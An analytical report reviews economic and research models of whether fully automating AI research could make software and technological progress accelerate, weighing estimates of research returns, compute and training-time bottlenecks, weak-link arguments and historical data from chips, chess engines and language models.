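The limits are looser if a company can do more of one task to make up for less of another. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation. With unlimited AI labour, automating half the tasks could raise research output about sixfold, and automating 90 per cent could raise it about 370-fold. Amdahl's law is the strictest case, where σ is zero.

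Tadepalli finds that, for any σ below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if AI capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If AI becomes more capable but takes just as much compute to run, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and progress slows. Efficiency gains alone would add researchers, but progress would stall on the work that only people can do.

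Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the cost of running AI looks like the tighter constraint. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

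He defines efficiency broadly. An AI that does a task better at the same cost counts as more efficient, so even superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue would be an efficiency gain. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't account for the ceilings described above. In practice, running AIs and running experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Shifting chips like this gives a company more AI labour without making AI cheaper, but it can't go on for long, and it may leave fewer chips for experiments.

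### The time it takes to train a model

Suppose a company spends nine months on research for each new model and three months training it. If AI made the research instant, the company could produce a model every three months instead of every twelve, four times as often. If research and training took three months each, even instant research would only double its output of models. Training time limits the number of models rather than the progress in each, since a company could combine several improvements in one training run. But its AI researchers don't benefit from those improvements until the run finishes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) likewise finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on each other.

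Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further is not worthwhile. One reason is that a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If software progress accelerated, waiting would become more attractive, which would push companies towards shorter runs.

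They could use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much this would delay acceleration. In its central case, software has to double five times for the pace of software progress to double, as in the earlier worked example with an r of 1.5. A sixth doubling is then needed to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but still happens. In an extreme case where one doubling of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, two are needed.

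That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while a training run still takes 100 days. In one version, progress would have reached its mathematical limit in five months if every improvement took effect immediately. Retraining extended this to 16 months, or to ten if the first run took 30 days instead of 100.

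The other way around the limit is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by reducing the compute needed to run it. This is especially useful if Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the tighter constraint, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers almost immediately. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

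Another approach is to estimate how much research productivity rises as AI improves, without modelling each bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues do this, and calculate that progress accelerates on its own only if research productivity rises by more than about 15 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues also take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. With r at 1, each doubling of software must more than double research productivity for progress to accelerate on its own. A doubling spread over 4.5 points is about 15 per cent per point.

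They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit at the start of that period. For the benefit at the end, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The productivity gain would have had to be about twelvefold to meet the threshold.

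Small changes in the assumptions change this result a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes the engineers' own work rather than research as a whole. If labour and experiment compute count equally, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research productivity, a gain of about 4 per cent per point. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last eight, the recent rate would be 19 per cent, well above the threshold. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, and the original estimate would already meet it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

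Chan and colleagues relied on this calculation in September 2026 when they wrote that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. The evidence behind it was already several months old, as the paper first circulated in July and the engineers' fourfold figure dates from April. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace is for October, when the company had newer models.

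However, the doubling measures how much AI has already sped up progress, while the threshold concerns how much the next improvement will add. The doubling therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, a company's AI can begin to amplify its own progress before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without such amplification. To find out whether a company has crossed the threshold, researchers would have to measure how much its productivity rises from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing this with a randomised trial.

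## Models of technology as a whole

Most of the models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed and leave out the rest of technology. Economists have also built models in which AI speeds up chip design, factory building and research in general, and some of the gains provide more and better hardware for AI.

### Loops beyond software

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which can run more AI. In the chip production loop, it helps build more factories, which make more chips of any given design. A further loop runs through the whole economy, because AI raises output and people can spend part of the extra income on chips and research.

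The loops run at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The delays in today's industry are roughly as follows.

| Loop | What has to happen | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find an improvement, train or adjust a model, put it to work | Days to months |
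| Chip technology | Design a chip, test it, manufacture it, install it | One to three years |
| Chip production | Build factories and the machines that go in them | Several years |
| Economic output | Earn money from AI, invest it, build data centres and laboratories | One to several years |

Better chips also spread more slowly than better software. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy that AI is automating, has separate equations for the two. Software gains apply to every chip already running, but a better chip design helps only when someone buys new chips. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might buy another 50,000 in a year. Software that is twice as efficient would double what all its chips can do. If instead the new chips were twice as fast as the old ones, the company would end the year with a third more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

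In the earlier example with r at 0.7, the company's doubled pace faded back to the human pace in 22 months. Because of these delays, a chip that AI started designing at the beginning of that period might only just be arriving in data centres at the end. The hardware loops could start a second acceleration, but they would probably come too late to keep the first one going.

The slower loops may be more dependable, though. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The slowest loop, chip production, is therefore also the most likely to keep going. One reason is that a second chip factory doesn't require new ideas. If AI and robots can build and run one factory, they can build and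 run another, until they run short of materials, energy or land. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of full automation, likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

### Why two fading loops can accelerate together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into one model. The model divides the economy into research sectors and sectors that make goods. Progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Each sector has its own diminishing returns. If the loops together are strong enough to overcome them, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising.

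A simplified version with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the number of chips stays the same. The amount of AI labour is then software efficiency times chip quality. Let r be 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips. Both are below 1, so progress in either sector alone would fade. If only software improves, a doubling of AI labour leads to 0.7 further doublings, those lead to about 0.5, and the gains keep shrinking towards zero. If both improve, a doubling of AI labour leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 of chip quality, which add up to 1.3 further doublings of AI labour. Those lead to about 1.7 more, so progress accelerates.

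In this simple case, progress accelerates when the r values add up to more than 1. If AI does only half of the research in each sector, and the halves combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, each r counts for half, so the total falls to 0.65 and progress fades. If each doubling of AI labour also makes the economy rich enough to buy 0.4 doublings' worth of extra chips, this economic loop raises the total to 1.05, just above the threshold, even though no single loop in the example comes close to 1.

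The hardware version of this idea is older than most of the work on software. Ord notes that in 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote down equations for AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. The 2026 model adds the rest of the economy. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that three things are enough to tell whether their model economy explodes: labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

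Past data on research productivity imply that growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Taking over 8 per cent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating chip research raises growth far more than automating the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

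Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to get anywhere near that point, and they list physical constraints on building computing power among the things that will determine the timing. The most important caveat is that the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation both assume that enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human labour on the rest. The main rival model does not make that assumption.

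### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the basic model, argues that a modern economy is more like a chain, in which one weak link limits the whole. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up because cold had stiffened a rubber seal, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Jones's favourite economic example is computing. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his argument by the managing editor of the journal that published it, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

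Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the largest gain that AI could bring if it made some tasks free and unlimited and changed nothing else:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The results depend heavily on σ.

| Tasks that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
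|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth richer. A later illustration by Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, implies a more pessimistic σ of about 0.2, because unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19 per cent even though cognitive work makes up half of all inputs.

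These figures are low because they leave the people and machines that AI replaces idle. If σ is 0.3 and they all moved to the remaining work, and were as productive there as those already doing it, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by nearly 80 per cent. Even the smaller gain of just under a fifth, spread over ten years, would add almost two percentage points a year to growth. That would nearly double the American rate for a decade, after which the extra growth would stop. The weak-links argument therefore leaves room for a temporary doubling of economic growth but is much harder to square with a tenfold increase.

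### What the simulations show about timing

The one-off calculation ignores feedback, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 per cent a year, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 per cent a year, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

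In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, Jones (2026) gives newer figures for the fast case, with growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040. He concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at more than twice the usual American rate, which did not happen. It is therefore safer to rely on the interval than on the dates, with an explosion coming roughly 40 years after machines in general start to improve as fast as computers.

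The two sides disagree about σ, and there is some historical evidence on it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If tasks combined in the Cobb-Douglas way and all mattered equally, labour's share of income would have fallen from about two thirds to about a fifth. It actually fell from 65 to 58 per cent. The tasks left to people became more valuable as they became scarcer, as one would expect if σ is well below 1. Machines have also taken over far more than 13 per cent of tasks without growth speeding up, which is a serious problem for the 13 per cent threshold.

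The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Jones and Tonetti got their automation figures by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in which years, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as those figures indicate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's own equations imply how quickly that would have to be. As long as labour's share of income stays the same, income per person grows at:

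rate at which people themselves improve + x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. (A small term for other changes in productivity is left out.) Since 1950, x has been about 1.7 per cent, so the share of tasks that people do has halved about every 40 years. With σ at 0.3, doubling growth from 2 to 4 per cent would take an x of about 3.1 per cent. For growth of 30 per cent, x would have to be about 21 per cent, and people's share of tasks would have to halve about every three years.

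Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 for this reason. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030. After that, the scarce links would be things like energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. The argument relies on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. This is its weakest step, because robots have to be manufactured and have to work reliably in places that weren't designed for them. But if the robot forecast were right, Jones and Tonetti's model would also give fast growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to this disagreement over weak links.

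Jones and Tonetti's model is also a poor guide to the next few years inside AI companies. In it, ideas and goods come from the same mix of tasks, so research is automated only as fast as everything else. But AI companies are automating their own research long before anyone automates house wiring or kindergartens. The model is of some use for estimating how quickly that research would change the economy, but it can't represent software progress that is much faster than progress elsewhere.

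### Years of progress per calendar year

GDP is an awkward measure of technological progress, because a country can invent things faster without getting richer straight away. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a more direct measure, which in this report's terms is the pace multiplier for physical technology. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in physical technologies such as computer hardware, batteries, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, counting a year of progress as their average annual progress over the past 20 years or so.

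Cotra describes three views. In the fast view, AI software becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. If 200 years of progress took six months, the yardstick would be at 400. In the slow view, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include robots, mines, power stations and chip factories, so the world takes years to become unrecognisable. In the third view, there is no takeoff. AI might make research modestly faster, or might only keep progress from slowing down, which would leave the yardstick at about 1.

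Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years. If that meant five years, the speedup would be 20-fold, between the figures for Cotra's sceptics and the fastest scenario. People with any of these views can agree that AI will do all the thinking, but they differ on how much of the time needed to develop a technology is spent thinking.

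A new kind of battery might take people ten years to bring to market, with two years for analysis and design, three for laboratory tests, and five to arrange supplies of materials and build a factory. If AI did the analysis and design instantly, the battery would take eight years, making development 1.25 times as fast. If AI also predicted results well enough to cut the tests to one year, development would be about 1.7 times as fast. If robots then cut the work on materials and construction to one year, it would be 5 times as fast. For development to be 100 times as fast, the whole process would have to take about five weeks. Companies could develop many batteries at once, but wherever one generation builds on what people learned from the last, they would still have to wait for the earlier one.

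Sceptics expect progress to stop near the first of these numbers. People who expect a slow takeoff think robots will eventually bring it past the third. People who expect a fast takeoff think a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around the slow steps, for example by using molecular machines to make things without a conventional factory. Nobody has good evidence on this, because it depends on technologies that do not exist.

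The delays also vary by field. An AI that understood biology perfectly might need fewer drug trials, but a regulator might still insist on a ten-year safety study, which the AI could not make finish early. A spacecraft company has fewer approvals to wait for but needs specialised materials from suppliers that may take years to expand. Chan and colleagues name experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation as reasons even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless car won a US government desert race in 2005.

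### When software races ahead

AI software could therefore improve very quickly for some time while technology in general speeds up only a little. If software moved at ten times its old pace for two years, while batteries, materials and machines moved at 1.25 times theirs, AI software would make 20 years of progress and physical technology two and a half. Cotra includes a period like this even in the fast view, since physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion. The views differ over whether it would last months or decades.

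During such a period, chips would improve at close to the usual rate, so the limits on experiments and training described earlier would apply almost in full to software progress. If the software loop faded under those limits, the AI it had already produced might be good enough to speed up chip design and robotics, and progress could pick up again some years later.

AI could transform software, mathematics and computer security while the rest of the economy looked much the same, because these fields depend little on physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that harmful uses may also face fewer delays than the defences against them. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Jones makes the same point about weak links. They delay the benefits of AI because nearly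 all of them have to be strengthened, but they bring forward the dangers because an attacker needs to break only one.

Economic statistics would be a poor way to detect any of this. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, if σ is 0.5 or below, even unlimited free software would raise GDP by no more than about 2 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for the growth of an ordinary good year.

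## Historical data on the returns to research

Researchers have to estimate r indirectly. They measure how much research a field did over some period and how much its technology improved, then find the value of r at which the basic model would produce that much improvement from that much research.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the number of times a technology doubled by the number of times research input doubled. Suppose that over ten years a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 8,000, and its technology becomes 16 times better at a steady pace. Research input has doubled three times and the technology four times, so r is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3. This method works because the technology improved at a steady pace, so growth in research must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

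If the pace wasn't steady, the division gives the wrong answer. If the field had made most of its 16-fold gain in the first five years, progress would have slowed even as the number of researchers grew, and the true r would be below 1.3. Correcting for this requires measurements from throughout the period, which exist for few technologies.

### Chips, crops, medicines and the economy

The best-known data of this kind are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Charles Jones (who also developed the growth equation) and colleagues. They compared research effort with the progress it produced in various industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, was falling sharply. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early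 1970s. Research effort in agriculture and drug development also had to grow substantially to keep progress at the same rate.

For the whole American economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed these data. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent.

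Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. It doesn't show that r is below 1, so it doesn't rule out an acceleration that feeds on itself. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, in roughly four decades. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, which makes r about 5. In the economy as a whole, research doubled nearly five times while productivity doubled only 1.3 times, which makes r about 0.27. (Bloom and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to 0.32.) Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in the two cases, but r differs nearly twentyfold because chips improved so much more.

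Suppose AI did all the research, both on chips and across the economy, and the amount of research rose in proportion to the technology. Chip research would then grow by about 40 per cent a year, more than the 7 per cent that was enough to keep the pace of progress steady, so progress would accelerate. Research across the economy would grow by 1.4 per cent a year, less than the 5 per cent that was needed, so progress would slow. A single permanent doubling of research would eventually make chips about 32 times denser than they would otherwise have been, but the economy only about a fifth more productive.

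The value of r therefore varies between technologies. AI research could keep accelerating itself even if technology in general did not, and an estimate of r for the whole economy is a poor guide to r for AI software.

The comparison between fields is also rough, because r depends on how one measures the technology. If engineers measured chips by the square root of their density, r would be half as large. Erdil and colleagues note that for some measures of efficiency it isn't clear whether to use the figure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. The dividing line at 1 has its usual meaning only if doubling the measure doubles the amount of research AI can do. Chip density comes fairly close to this, since denser chips can run more AI researchers, but total factor productivity does not. Chan and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which covers equipment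 as well as people. Adding people alone would achieve less, so the r for labour is lower.

The economy-wide estimate is also weak because research and productivity rose together so smoothly that 66 yearly observations were worth only about three for estimating λ and β separately. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the yearly figures, they got an r of 0.25, close to the simple division. But they couldn't rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that λ was zero and the number of researchers had made no difference to productivity. They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers raised productivity must have other reasons, not that research is useless.

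Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the decline depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other technologies. They left it out because they didn't know how to add up all the relevant research.

### Chess engines and other software

Software is closer to AI research, and Erdil and colleagues found their best data in Stockfish, a free chess program. Its contributors propose changes and test them on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the program's strength from 2013 to 2024, which they converted into how much computation it needed to play at a given level. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day.

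Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The full model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because testing grew too slowly to sustain that pace of improvement. With the fitted exponents (λ of 0.39 and β of 0.48), 23 per cent more testing a year supports improvement of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. Someone using only the two averages would conclude that chess research was far above the threshold for acceleration, when it was probably a little below.

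Here the data do show a statistically significant link between research and progress. But contributors may run more tests when the ideas look promising, in which case the prospect of progress is partly driving the research. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and didn't find one.

For each of four other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of authors publishing in the field. Because one data point cannot determine a model with several unknowns, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and shifts the probability towards those that fit the data. Their starting range for r was 0.03 to 37. The table gives the results, with a 90 per cent range for chess calculated from its standard error.

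| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 1.5 years | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

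Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

The central estimate is above 1 in all four fields with a single data point, and below 1 in chess, the field with good data. Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, gives most weight to chess and calls it weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Logic solvers are the only field whose whole range lies above 1, but their two-year doubling time was not measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a study that found better algorithms had contributed at least as much to solvers as better hardware.

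### Newer estimates for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting papers on each subject in a public database. For output, they used published estimates of how quickly software had improved. For language models, for example, they assumed that the training compute needed to reach a given performance falls to about a third of its previous level each year.

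Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so both include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The result for language models is the most relevant to present-day AI and, taken at face value, is fairly strong evidence that r is above 1. But all three ranges depend on the model being right and on the paper counts measuring the right thing. Erdil and colleagues had already warned that with one data point, such ranges don't capture the full uncertainty.

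### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a tenfold pace of progress after full automation. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

1. The pace grows as A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of the software therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling then takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or 76 per cent, as long as the one before.
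3. For the pace to rise tenfold, the software has to double about 8.5 times, which is a 360-fold improvement.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on. Nine doublings, slightly more than necessary, take about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears.

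The arithmetic is right, but the 17-month figure depends heavily on λ − β, which the data constrain much less than they constrain r. If research and technology both grow at steady rates, the simple division gives r, but any pair of exponents with the same ratio fits equally well. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90 per cent range for λ ran from 0.3 to 6. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent alone.

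The next table repeats the calculation with other values of λ, including 0.6, which Davidson and Houlden assume, and 0.4, which is roughly the estimate from chess. Chess is the only one of these fields with enough data to estimate λ reliably.

| r | Years to a tenfold pace, λ = 1.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

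With r anywhere between 1.2 and 1.9, then, the same method gives between one and nearly eight years.

The initial rate of progress is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which means that software improves more than sixfold a year, whereas Ho and Whitfill put progress in language models at about threefold a year. At the slower rate, Chan and colleagues' 17 months would become about 29. But if software has been improving sixfold a year, r is probably higher than Ho and Whitfill estimated, because the same research would have produced more progress. Any jump in pace at the moment of full automation, which Chan and colleagues leave out, would shorten the time.

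### Computing power grew at the same time

The most serious problem is that AI companies were adding chips and researchers at the same time. If the extra experiments those chips allowed produced much of the progress, then dividing progress by the growth in researchers overstates how productive the researchers were. The resulting estimate of r would be too high for an explosion driven by software alone, in which AI labour grows quickly and the stock of chips stays the same.

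Ho and Whitfill's second estimate, based on figures for OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025, shows how much this could matter. In an average year, staff numbers doubled about 1.2 times, spending on compute 1.9 times and the efficiency of language-model training 1.6 times. If staff are the only research input counted, r is 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead give compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of OpenAI's research spending. Research input then doubled about 1.7 times a year, and r is just below 1.

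That r still describes a company whose staff and compute are both growing. If compute stopped growing, only the third of research input that comes from labour could respond to better AI. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the number to compare with 1 is then a third of r, or about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers the estimates based on paper counts from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would accelerate on fixed hardware only if r were above 3, which is near the top of the range for language models and above the ranges for the other two fields.

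The same figures for one company can therefore give an r of 1.3, an r just below 1, or an effective value of 0.3, depending on what compute is assumed to contribute. These differences are as large as the statistical uncertainty in the estimates. The two-thirds weight is also approximate. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59 per cent. Ho and Whitfill get about 75 per cent by counting only research staff, including their equity, and defining research more broadly. r would have to exceed 2.4 at the first weight and 4 at the second.

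The correction would be too large if better software also reduced the compute needed for each experiment. Chan and colleagues reply that AI researchers might also favour approaches that need less compute, or find some improvements without running experiments. If the number of useful experiments grew as fast as software efficiency, the supply of chips would not hold progress back and the original r would apply. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from company spending whether it would grow that fast.

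On the other hand, some past improvements might never have happened on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which are more efficient. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't regard its own estimates, most of them above 1, as strong evidence that software alone could cause an explosion.

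### Which researchers to count, and what counts as progress

Paper counts are a crude measure of research, even ignoring compute. For example, language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and these were largely inspired by work in computer vision. A count of papers about language misses that work, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that didn't help language models.

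The choice of which researchers to count as input can change r a lot, particularly in a young field. Suppose that 100 people work on a new technique in a discipline of 10,000. Ten years later, 800 people work on it, the discipline has grown to 20,000, and the technique is 16 times better. Then r is about 1.3 if only the specialists count, because input doubled three times, but 4 if the whole discipline contributed, because input doubled only once.

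Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI estimate is too low because it omits academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in AI companies. But they also say that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models. Chan and colleagues think errors in measuring labour could bias estimates of r in either direction.

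Existing estimates for AI research mostly concern training efficiency, which is how much compute it takes to produce a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how much compute a finished model needs, and this efficiency may have been improving faster. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of the fall came from better hardware. Most estimates also leave out gains made after a model's initial training, such as those from further fine-tuning and better tools, and including these would raise r.

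Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement, so they also had to assume that the rate was constant. They note that progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For chess, where progress was unsustainably fast for the amount of research, using averages in the simple division overstated r almost threefold. If AI progress has instead been accelerating by more than the average suggests, the division could understate r.

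### From thousands of researchers to millions

Even a perfect estimate of past r would describe a period when AI companies each employed at most a few thousand researchers and roughly doubled their staff every year. Full automation could multiply research labour by a thousand or more almost at once. The basic model sets no limit on how much of that labour can work in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of the software limits how much extra research can achieve at any one time. This model gives more plausible results when millions of researchers arrive suddenly, but it has another parameter to estimate, and the historical data are barely enough for the simpler model.

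The estimates also treat better AI as if it were more AI, and Ho and Whitfill don't know whether this makes the estimates of r too high or too low. If intelligence is extremely valuable in research, r should be higher. If intelligence has grown much more slowly than effective compute, as they think plausible, measuring progress by intelligence would give a lower r.

r may also not stay at its past level. Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1, and a single average growth rate for each field can't show whether it has already begun to fall.

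For these reasons, Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but they still conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. That is reasonable for diminishing returns alone, since most of the central estimates for software are above 1 and the best-measured one is only slightly below. The conclusion doesn't carry over to diminishing returns combined with a fixed supply of chips, where Ho and Whitfill's correction puts every estimate below 1. The historical data therefore give little support to a confident forecast that progress would be ten times as fast within 18 months of full automation, though they don't rule it out.

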